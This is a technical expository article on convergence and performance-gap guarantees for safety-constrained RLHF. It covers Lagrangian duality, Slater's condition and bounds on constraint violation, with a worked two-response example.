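# Convergence and performance-gap guarantees for constrained RLHF

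## The constrained RLHF problem and what a guarantee about it says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of its responses. In the constrained variant, annotators compare each pair separately for helpfulness and safety, and training then raises the model's expected helpfulness while keeping its expected safety above a set level. The two aims conflict on some prompts. For example, a model that refuses every request that sounds dangerous is safe but not very helpful. Since 2024, a few theoretical papers have bounded how far a model trained this way can fall short of the best model that meets the safety level, and how far its safety can fall below that level.

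In the theory, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to each prompt $x$.

### Scores from comparisons

An annotator who compares two responses records which one is better and nothing about how much better. Most work on the subject fills that gap with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 article on paired comparisons. The model supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

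$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the logistic curve, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The logistic curve is convenient but not required. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) allows other smooth increasing curves, provided the curve that annotators follow is known.

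Nobody observes $r$, so the next step is to estimate it by maximum likelihood. Out of some family of functions, usually neural networks, one picks the function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If $y_i^w$ is the winner and $y_i^l$ the loser of comparison $i$, that function is

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

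The safety comparisons yield a second function, the safety reward $s(x,y)$, in the same way.

Comparisons carry information only about differences in reward, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. This shift doesn't matter for helpfulness, because the ranking of policies stays the same, but it moves every policy relative to a safety threshold, which is an absolute level. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets the zero of the scale by also asking annotators to label each individual response as harmful or harmless. Its fitting procedure treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the trained policy to beat an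 existing model's expected safety by some margin, so a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already learned from good example answers. That model also serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A fitted reward is only a proxy for what people want, and Huang and colleagues note that maximising the proxy alone often makes a model worse by the true standard. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the objective becomes

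$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expectation is over prompts and the trained policy's responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the reference policy must increase helpfulness to improve the objective.

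### The constrained problem

With these pieces the problem is short to write down:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(x,y)] \ge b.$$

Its solution, $\pi^*$, is the optimal constrained policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this notation. Other papers define a cost, $-s$, and set an upper bound on it. Liu and colleagues depart further by treating a conversation as a sequence with no fixed end, rewarding every step, discounting the later ones, and omitting the KL penalty. Their $b$ is therefore a lower bound on a discounted sum, and their rates do not transfer directly to the problem above.

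The constraint applies to an average, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones, and even a perfect solution to the constrained problem can give some users harmful answers. Dai and colleagues started with the stricter requirement that every response to every prompt be safe, but replaced it with a constraint on the expectation because reinforcement learning could not readily enforce it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same replacement for the same reason.

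### The Lagrangian, the Gibbs policy and Slater's condition

The usual way to handle a constraint is to put a price on it. The Lagrangian adds to the objective the margin by which a policy clears the threshold, times a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(x,y)] - b\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the constraint has gone, and what remains is ordinary RLHF with the combined reward $r + \lambda s$. The best policy for that reward has an explicit formula. It is the Gibbs policy, which takes the reference policy's probabilities, multiplies each by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, and rescales so that they sum to one:

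$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big((r(x,y) + \lambda s(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

This is the maximiser over all conceivable policies, whether or not a given neural network can represent it.

The remaining question is whether some price reproduces the constrained optimum. It does under Slater's condition, which asks for at least one policy $\bar\pi$ that clears the threshold with room to spare:

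$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}[s(x,y)] \ge b + \xi \quad \text{for some } \xi > 0.$$

The room $\xi$ is called the slack. Under the condition, there is a finite multiplier $\lambda^*$ whose Gibbs policy is $\pi^*$, and the Lagrangian there equals $J(\pi^*)$, a property known as strong duality. Wachi and colleagues also show that $\lambda^* \le (J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi))/\xi$, so a large slack leaves only a short interval to search for the multiplier. Both they and Du and colleagues regard the condition as mild, since a model that declines every risky request would meet it, however unhelpful it might be. Du and colleagues' algorithm also needs an upper bound on the ratio in this inequality as an input, which they tune by trial in their experiments.

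Strong duality is a property of the problem, though, and doesn't guarantee that a training run will get near the right $\lambda$. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2024) prove strong duality for the Safe RLHF problem in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, but Du and colleagues count that paper among those with no guarantee for the resulting policy.

### Safe RLHF and the first proofs

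Safe RLHF, a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, brought the problem to language models. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the same responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues then trained separate networks as the reward model and the cost model. On test comparisons in the first round, the reward model's ordering matched the annotators' on 78% of pairs, and the cost model's matched on 74%.

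Dai and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. It raises $\lambda$ when a moving average of the cost of the model's responses exceeds the limit, which gives safety more weight in the following updates, and lowers it when the average drops below the limit. They ran three rounds of data collection and training, starting from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. On a set of evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53% to about 2.5%. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 instead of the changing multiplier, and report that none of them balanced the two aims as well.

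These results are experimental evidence about particular models, and no theorem in the paper bounds the performance gap or constraint violation of the policy it produces. The algorithm also solves a slightly different problem from the one stated above. It splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, then divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. Relative to the helpfulness reward, the penalty has an effective weight of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which changes with $\lambda$. The algorithm also adds a loss that keeps the model close to its original fine-tuning text. A theorem about the problem stated above would therefore not automatically cover Safe RLHF as Dai and colleagues ran it.

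Proofs for methods of this kind began to appear in 2024, with papers by Wachi and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Du and colleagues followed in 2025 and Liu and colleagues in 2026.

### An example with two responses

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a problem small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and two possible responses. Response A is helpful but unsafe ($r=1$, $s=0$), and response B is safe but unhelpful ($r=0$, $s=1$). The threshold is $b=0.7$, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.3, and $\beta=0.05$. (The paper subtracts the threshold from the safety scores in advance, so its scores are −0.7 and 0.3.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would pick A as the more helpful response 73% of the time and B as the safer one equally often.

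A policy here is a single number, the probability $p$ of giving A. Expected helpfulness is $p$ and expected safety is $1-p$, so the constraint reads $1-p \ge 0.7$, or $p \le 0.3$. The problem is to maximise

$$p - 0.05\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, 0.3) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le 0.3.$$

At $p=0.3$ the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and the objective is 0.3. A smaller $p$ lowers helpfulness and adds a penalty, while a larger $p$ violates the constraint. The optimal constrained policy is therefore the reference policy itself, as Li and colleagues observe.

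The multiplier follows from the Gibbs formula. With the combined reward $r+\lambda s$, response A scores 1 and response B scores $\lambda$, so the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(A)}{\pi_\lambda(B)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\, e^{(1-\lambda)/0.05}.$$

These equal the reference policy's odds, 0.3 to 0.7, only when the exponent is zero, which gives $\lambda^*=1$. $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the optimal objective rises as the safety threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 would let $p$ rise to 0.31 and the objective rise by almost exactly 0.01.

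Two other policies help to fix the scale.

| Policy | Probability of A | Expected safety | KL divergence | Objective | Meets $b=0.7$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.357 | −0.018 | Yes, with slack 0.3 |
| Reference policy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.300 | Yes, exactly |
| Gibbs policy with $\lambda=0$ | almost 1 | almost 0 | 1.204 | 0.940 | No |

Slater's condition holds because the policy that always gives B is strictly feasible. With this policy, the upper bound from Wachi and colleagues gives $\lambda^* \le (0.300+0.018)/0.3 \approx 1.06$, close to the true value. The bottom row shows what unconstrained RLHF would produce. A penalty weight of 0.05 is far too small to keep the policy from giving a helpful but unsafe answer, so only the constraint limits such answers.

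The best permitted policy still gives the unsafe response three times in ten, because the threshold applies to an average. Unusually, the model in this example is already optimal before any training, so any gap or violation after a run that starts from the reference policy comes from the algorithm or from errors in the fitted rewards.

### The general form of a guarantee

A guarantee concerns a particular policy $\hat\pi$ that a particular algorithm returns. Under stated assumptions, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

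$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}(K,N) \quad \text{and} \quad \max\{0,\; b - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[s(x,y)]\} \le \varepsilon_{\text{viol}}(K,N),$$

where $K$ counts training steps and $N$ stands for the amount of data. The left-hand quantities are the performance gap and the constraint violation, and both right-hand sides shrink as $K$ and $N$ grow.

The main theorem of Du and colleagues gives one such guarantee for a method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward network. In each of $K$ rounds, the method trains a policy for the current multiplier, collects new harm labels on that policy's responses, and uses them to adjust the multiplier. It then returns one of the $K$ policies, drawn at random. Both bounds contain a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving that term takes four times as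 many rounds. They also contain terms for the finite number of harm labels and for how well the comparisons cover the relevant responses, which extra rounds do not reduce. The theorem gives the bounds only up to constant factors, so it describes how the errors shrink but does not give a numerical bound for a particular run.

The assumptions include the Bradley–Terry model, bounded rewards, Slater's condition and the use of the algorithm as analyzed. Collecting new human labels in every round is expensive, and in their experiments Du and colleagues either fixed the multiplier in advance or used an existing cost model in place of the annotators. The theorem does not directly cover those versions. Papers also differ in which $r$ and $s$ they use. Du and colleagues measure the gap and the violation by the hidden rewards behind the annotators' choices, whereas Li and colleagues take the fitted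 rewards as given and bound the distance to the best policy for those rewards.

The probability $1-\delta$ refers to the randomness in the data and in the sampling during training. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the runs would produce a policy outside the bounds. This probability does not measure how often a trained policy gives a safe response. Suppose that, in the two-response example, a theorem gave 0.05 for both bounds with probability 0.95. The violation bound would mean an expected safety of at least 0.65, so $p \le 0.35$. The gap bound would mean an objective of at least 0.25, so $p$ would be at least about 0.25. With 95% confidence, then, the trained policy would give the unsafe response between about 25% and 35% of the time.

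## Performance gap and constraint violation: two numbers that must be read together

Let $S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s(x,y)]$ be a policy's expected safety. The performance gap and the constraint violation of $\pi$ are then

$$G(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi), \qquad V(\pi) = \max\{0,\; b - S(\pi)\}.$$

$J(\pi^*)$ is the highest objective among the policies that meet the constraint, so every policy that meets it has a gap $G \ge 0$. Its violation $V$ is 0, however safe the policy is. A policy that breaks the constraint has $V > 0$ and can have a higher objective than $J(\pi^*)$, which makes its gap negative.

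Theorems bound the gap from above, but in the two-response example such a bound alone doesn't establish that a policy is good. The policy that maximizes reward without the constraint almost always gives A. Its gap is $0.30 - 0.94 = -0.64$, which satisfies any upper bound a theorem could give, yet its violation is 0.70. The policy that always gives B has no violation but a gap of 0.32.

A theorem in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives a less artificial example of the same point. The algorithm starts with $\lambda = 0$ and raises it step by step. The upper bound on the gap depends on the errors in the fitted rewards but not on the number of steps, so it holds even after zero steps, when the algorithm would return the policy that ignores the constraint. Only the violation bound improves with more steps. Latham and Moharrami therefore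 warn that the gap bound is one-sided and should be read alongside the violation bound.

### How negative the gap can be

Strong duality limits what a policy can gain by breaking the constraint. At $\lambda^*$ the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies equals $J(\pi^*)$, so for every policy $\pi$

$$J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi) + \lambda^*\big(S(\pi) - b\big).$$

Since $S(\pi) - b$ is at least $-V(\pi)$, this rearranges to

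$$G(\pi) \ge -\lambda^* V(\pi).$$

Each unit of violation can therefore raise the objective by at most $\lambda^*$ units. In the example, $\lambda^* = 1$, and the policy that almost always gives A gains 0.64 from a violation of 0.70. The KL penalty accounts for the 0.06 difference.

### From one inequality to two bounds

The lower bound on the gap is what allows a proof to extract a violation bound from a single inequality about the two quantities together. Suppose that an analysis of some algorithm has established, for the returned policy $\hat\pi$,

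$$G(\hat\pi) + C\,V(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with } C \ge 2\lambda^*.$$

The violation is never negative, so $G(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$ follows at once. For the violation, replace the gap by its lower bound:

$$(C - \lambda^*)\,V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; G(\hat\pi) + C\,V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Because $\lambda^* \le C/2$, the factor on the left is at least $C/2$, and so

$$V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{C}.$$

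Substituting this into the lower bound gives $G(\hat\pi) \ge -\varepsilon$, so the gap is within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The factor of two is for convenience; any $C > \lambda^*$ works and gives a violation bound of $\varepsilon/(C-\lambda^*)$.

The example shows what goes wrong when $C$ is too small.

| Policy | Gap | Violation | Gap + 0.5 × violation | Gap + 1 × violation | Gap + 2 × violation |
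|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Reference policy (optimal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time | −0.196 | 0.200 | −0.096 | 0.004 | 0.204 |
| A almost always | −0.640 | 0.700 | −0.290 | 0.060 | 0.760 |

With $C = 0.5$, the two unsafe policies have lower combined errors than the optimal one. With $C = 1$, which equals $\lambda^*$, their errors are positive but look negligible. With $C = 2$, the argument bounds their violations by 0.204 and 0.760, close to the true values of 0.200 and 0.700.

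### Why the proof needs a ceiling on the multiplier

The combined inequality usually comes from the way a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, treats $\lambda$. The method keeps the multiplier inside a fixed interval $[0, C]$. Its analysis compares the run with each fixed multiplier in that interval and yields

$$J(\pi^*) - \bar J + \lambda\,(b - \bar S) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \lambda \in [0, C],$$

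where $\bar J$ and $\bar S$ are averages over the rounds of training, so violations in some rounds can cancel against caution in others. Choosing $\lambda = C$ if $\bar S$ is below the threshold, and $\lambda = 0$ if it isn't, gives the inequality that the proof started from, for the averages. The comparison says nothing about multipliers outside the interval. Whoever runs the method must therefore fix a $C$ of at least $2\lambda^*$ in advance, and that takes a known upper bound on $\lambda^*$, which is itself unknown.

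Capping the multiplier below $\lambda^*$ can make the algorithm fail as well as invalidate the proof. If the multiplier in the example can't exceed 0.5, the best policy at 0.5 still gives A more than 99.9% of the time, however long training lasts.

The papers set their ceilings on the multiplier in different ways. Liu and colleagues use the range of the rewards. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and $\lambda^*$ is at most this total divided by the slack $\xi$. They set the ceiling to twice that bound. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a slack of 0.3, the ceiling is about 67, and computing it still requires knowing the slack. Du and colleagues, whose algorithm takes an upper bound $\rho$ on $\lambda^*$ as an input, keep the multiplier in $[0, 2\rho]$. They set this ceiling to 10 in the experiment where they adapted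 the multiplier.

Latham and Moharrami compute an upper bound on the multiplier from the preference data. They find the safest policy under the fitted safety reward and estimate its objective and slack, allowing for errors in both fitted rewards. They replace the unknown $J(\pi^*)$ with the best objective attainable without the constraint, which is at least as high. For the two-response example with exact rewards, the bound is $(0.940 + 0.018)/0.3 \approx 3.2$, which is about three times the true multiplier but can be computed without solving the constrained problem.

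A very high ceiling $C$ doesn't by itself make the violation bound $2\varepsilon/C$ tiny, because $\varepsilon$ normally grows with $C$ too. In Du and colleagues' gap bound, for example, the ceiling $\rho$ multiplies the errors from the harm labels and from the safety comparisons. Their violation bound divides the resulting terms by $\rho$, so for these terms a larger ceiling loosens the gap bound and leaves the violation bound about the same.

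### Objective, reward and distance between policies

Papers also measure the gap in different currencies. Du and colleagues and Latham and Moharrami use the KL-penalised objective $J$, whereas Liu and colleagues use expected reward alone. The difference matters when the penalty is large. Suppose that in the example $\beta$ is 2 instead of 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.7. The policy with the best penalised objective then gives A with probability 0.41, although the constraint would permit 0.50. Its objective gap is zero, yet it falls 0.09 short of the helpfulness that the constraint allows. In general, if $\pi_r$ is the most helpful policy that meets the constraint, the shortfall in helpfulness is at most

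$$G(\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

because $J(\pi^*)$ is at least $J(\pi_r)$. The second term is the price of staying near the reference policy, and better training does not lower it.

In exchange, the penalty makes it possible to infer from the scores how close two policies are. Without it, two policies could earn the same helpfulness and safety with quite different responses. With it, the optimal constrained policy is the Gibbs policy for the reward $r + \lambda^* s$, and taking logarithms in the Gibbs formula gives

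$$r + \lambda^* s = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_{\lambda^*}(x).$$

Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves a constant, equal to $J(\pi^*)$, minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Hence

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = G(\pi) + \lambda^*\big(b - S(\pi)\big) \le G(\pi) + \lambda^* V(\pi).$$

For the policy that almost always gives A, the equation becomes $0.05 \times 1.204 = -0.64 + 0.70$. Latham and Moharrami's proof of their gap bound uses the same identity, applied to the fitted rewards.

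Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the KL divergence into a difference in probabilities. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, and the inequality says that $\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. The Lagrangian therefore falls at least quadratically as a policy moves away from $\pi^*$, a property called strong concavity. If the combined inequality holds with error $\varepsilon$, then

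$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}},$$

on average over prompts. With $\beta = 0.05$, an error of 0.001 places every probability within 0.1 of its optimal value, and an error of 0.01 only within 0.32. The small penalty weights that people use in practice thus make this a weak bound.

Li and colleagues bound the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the final policy, plus the squared error in the multiplier. They don't state a separate bound on the constraint violation, but their result implies one. If safety rewards span a range of 1, for example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the violation to 0.1.

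### Kinds of guarantee

Two theorems that both promise "convergence" can differ in several further respects.

Under an asymptotic guarantee, the error tends to zero but may take arbitrarily long to do so, while a guarantee with a rate bounds the error after a given amount of training or data. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) drew this contrast for learning from comparisons without a constraint. The one earlier method with a proof, by Novoseller and colleagues, had a rate that depended on its estimates converging asymptotically, which could take time exponential in the episode length. With a simulator of the environment, the method of Xu and colleagues finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of comparisons that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

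A guarantee of reaching a stationary point means only that small changes to the policy's parameters no longer improve it noticeably, whereas a global guarantee compares the policy with the best one anywhere. Liu and colleagues claim a global guarantee and contrast it with earlier work by Zhang and Ying, who proved convergence to a stationary policy. In the example, if a single parameter sets the log-odds of A and the policy gives A one time in a thousand, the slope of the objective in that parameter is about 0.001. A test for near-stationarity could accept this policy, although its gap is 0.32.

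Guarantees in expectation bound the average over repeated training runs, while guarantees with high probability bound nearly every run. Liu and colleagues prove bounds in expectation. Du and colleagues, like Latham and Moharrami, prove high-probability bounds. A bound on the average violation still limits bad runs. If the average violation is 0.01, at most one run in ten can have a violation above 0.1. The same reasoning fails for the gap, because the gap can be negative. If two runs in three end with a policy that always gives B, and the third ends with one that almost always gives A, the average gap is about zero even though the average violation is 0.23.

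The last distinction is about which policies count.

- Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps of all policies used during training. A run with a gap of 0.3 for its first 100 steps and none afterwards has a cumulative regret of 30, even if it lasts for a million steps. Liu and colleagues' average gap is this sum divided by the number of steps.
- Simple regret is the gap of the one policy that the learner recommends at the end. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, proves bounds on it for a method that learns from comparisons of trajectories. They are Bayesian bounds, which average over a prior distribution on the unknown problem.
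- Final-policy error is the error of the last policy in the run, measured as a gap or as a distance. Li and colleagues' bound is an example. A recommended policy need not be the last one, and Du and colleagues return a randomly chosen one.

For a deployed model, the most informative guarantee would be a global, high-probability bound, with a rate, on both the performance gap and the constraint violation of the policy that people will use. Cumulative regret is the least informative of the three measures here, because a bad final policy can add little to the sum over a long run.

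### Three sources of error

Whatever its kind, a bound on the total error adds up contributions from different sources. Let $\pi_\Theta$ be the best policy that meets the constraint among those a given network can represent. Let $\pi_{\Theta,N}$ be the policy that would look best among them if one replaced the true rewards with rewards fitted to $N$ comparisons. The gap of the returned policy then splits exactly:

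$$G(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\Theta)}_{\text{policy class}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_\Theta) - J(\pi_{\Theta,N})}_{\text{preference data}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\Theta,N}) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Expected safety splits in the same way. Since $S(\pi^*) \ge b$, the three differences in safety together bound the violation.

More computation reduces the optimisation error, provided that the algorithm converges. In one algorithm by Liu and colleagues, the optimisation term falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ steps, but each step needs human comparisons for every state-action pair. Their second algorithm avoids this requirement, but its term falls only as $1/K^{1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

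More preference data reduce the second error, and how quickly depends on coverage, meaning how well the data inform the reward estimates for the responses that matter. Longer training does not reduce this error, because it only gets closer to the optimum for the wrong rewards. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the data error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of people who judge each comparison. For it to shrink as fast as the optimisation error, $M$ has to grow slightly faster than the number of training steps $K$, so quadrupling $K$ requires more than quadrupling $M$, which seems impractical with human annotators. The bound may be pessimistic, though. In a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, most of the improvement in the first algorithm's performance gap came from increasing the number of simulated judges from 16 to 64, and a further increase to 256 changed almost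 nothing.

Liu and colleagues also include a term, $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, for cutting off an endless conversation after $H$ steps. In their simulation, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 80$, this term is about 0.002 before constant factors.

Latham and Moharrami assume that the true rewards are linear in a known set of features. They point out that if this assumption fails, part of the second error, the error in the fitted rewards, may remain however many comparisons are collected. A richer reward model might remove it.

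The policy-class error depends on what the network can represent, so more steps or more comparisons do not reduce it. Liu and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Latham and Moharrami all assume it is zero by letting the policy take whatever probabilities the method calls for on each prompt. Li and colleagues treat restricted networks, but they measure the distance to the best policy within the restricted class, so their bound leaves out the first difference in the sum.

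The two-response example shows the other two errors, since one adjustable probability can represent every policy there. Suppose the fitted safety reward gives A a score of 0.1 instead of 0, so the constraint appears to allow $p = 0.333$ instead of 0.30, and training stops early, at $p = 0.35$. The violation is 0.05, of which 0.033 comes from the data and 0.017 from optimisation. More training steps would bring $p$ down to 0.333, but only a better estimate of the safety reward would bring it to 0.30.

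## Finding the multiplier: guarantees when the best policy for each weight can be computed

Suppose the true rewards are known and the policy can assign any probabilities. The errors from preference data and from the policy class are then zero, and only the optimisation error remains. The Gibbs formula gives the best policy for each multiplier, so we only need to search for one number, $\lambda^*$, rather than over all policies.

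### The dual function

Taking logarithms in the Gibbs formula and substituting into the Lagrangian, as before but now for any $\lambda$, gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] - \lambda b - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique maximiser. The maximum, as a function of $\lambda$, is the dual function:

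$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)+\lambda s(x,y))/\beta}\Big] - \lambda b.$$

The inner expectation is $Z_\lambda(x)$, which statistical physicists call a partition function. Apart from the term $-\lambda b$, then, $D$ is $\beta$ times an expected log-partition function. In the two-response example,

$$D(\lambda) = 0.05\,\log\big(0.3\,e^{20} + 0.7\,e^{20\lambda}\big) - 0.7\lambda,$$

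which falls from 0.940 at $\lambda=0$ to 0.300 at $\lambda=1$ and then rises again.

A small increase in $\lambda$ moves probability towards the responses that are safer than the policy's average for that prompt. Differentiating the Gibbs formula makes this exact: $\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)$ changes at the rate $\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\,(s(x,y)-\bar s(x))/\beta$, where $\bar s(x)$ is that average. The first two derivatives of $D$ follow:

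$$D'(\lambda) = S(\pi_\lambda) - b, \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(s \mid x)\big].$$

The slope of $D$ is the margin by which $\pi_\lambda$ clears the threshold. When the slope is negative, its size is the constraint violation. The curvature is a variance divided by $\beta$, so it is never negative and $D$ is convex. Raising the multiplier therefore never makes the policy less safe on average. Huang and colleagues prove the same for several constraints, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. In that case, the multipliers are unique unless some combination of the safety rewards depends only on the prompt.

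A quantity confined to an interval of width $w$ has variance at most $w^2/4$, so if the safety rewards for each prompt lie in an interval of width $w$, the curvature is at most $w^2/(4\beta)$. $L$ without arguments denotes such an upper bound. In the example, $w=1$, so $L = 1/(4\times 0.05) = 5$. The actual curvature is $p(1-p)/0.05$, which is 4.2 at $\lambda^*$ but only about $10^{-7}$ at $\lambda=0$, where the policy almost always gives A.

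### Why Slater's condition matters

For $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian adds a non-negative amount to the objective of any policy $\pi$ that meets the constraint, so $J(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda) \le D(\lambda)$. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is therefore always at least $J(\pi^*)$. Strong duality means that its lowest value over $\lambda \ge 0$ equals $J(\pi^*)$, and the proof for this problem is short.

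Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy with slack $\xi > 0$. Then

$$D(\lambda) \ge L(\bar\pi,\lambda) \ge J(\bar\pi) + \lambda\xi.$$

The right-hand side rises without limit, so $D$ reaches its minimum at some finite $\lambda^*$. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the slope there is zero, so $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ meets the threshold exactly. If $\lambda^*$ is zero, the slope there is not negative, so the unconstrained optimum already meets the constraint. In both cases $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ meets the constraint and its objective equals $D(\lambda^*)$. No policy that meets the constraint can do better, so $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ is $\pi^*$.

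The argument fails without slack. If the example's threshold were 1, only the policy that always gives B would meet it. Every Gibbs policy gives A with positive probability, so the slope would be negative at every $\lambda$ and no finite multiplier would work.

At $\lambda^*$, $D$ equals $J(\pi^*)$, so the same inequality gives Wachi and colleagues' upper bound on the multiplier, which is 1.06 in the example. Replacing the unknown $D(\lambda^*)$ with $D(0)$ gives Latham and Moharrami's computable bound, $(D(0) - J(\bar\pi))/\xi$, which is 3.19.

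This substitution loosens the bound more as the slack shrinks. With a threshold of 0.99, the true multiplier is 1.19. The bound with the unknown optimum gives 1.24, while the computable one gives 96. Latham and Moharrami also offer a bound that divides the violation at $\lambda=0$ by the smallest curvature on the search interval. In the example, the curvature almost vanishes at both ends of $[0, 3.19]$, so this bound is useless, at nearly $10^{18}$.

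### Gradient descent on the dual

Since the slope of $D$ is the safety margin, a simple way to find $\lambda^*$ is to raise the multiplier while the policy is unsafe, by an amount proportional to the violation. Latham and Moharrami analyse this method in the September 2026 version of their paper. It starts at $\lambda_0=0$ and stops at once if the unconstrained policy already meets the threshold. Otherwise it repeats

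$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{b - S(\pi_{\lambda_t})}{L},$$

keeping the result between 0 and a ceiling $R \ge \lambda^*$. After $T$ steps it returns the final policy, $\pi_{\lambda_T}$. When the rewards are exact, their theorem gives

$$V(\pi_{\lambda_T}) \le \frac{LR}{T+1}.$$

The proof needs little more than the curvature ceiling. Let $v_t$ be the violation at step $t$. The slope is zero at $\lambda^*$ and changes at a rate of at most $L$, so $v_t \le L(\lambda^* - \lambda_t)$. A step of length $v_t/L$ therefore never overshoots $\lambda^*$. The multipliers rise towards $\lambda^*$ from below, and the violations shrink. The final multiplier is the sum of all the steps, none of which was shorter than $v_T/L$, so $\lambda_T \ge T v_T/L$. The remaining distance, $\lambda^* - \lambda_T$, is also at least $v_T/L$. Adding the two gives $\lambda^* \ge (T+1)\,v_T/L$, or

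$$v_T \le \frac{L\lambda^*}{T+1} \le \frac{LR}{T+1}.$$

A more generic argument would first bound the gap between $D(\lambda_T)$ and its minimum, then use that to bound the constraint violation. The resulting bound is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which in the example is still above 1 after 100 steps.

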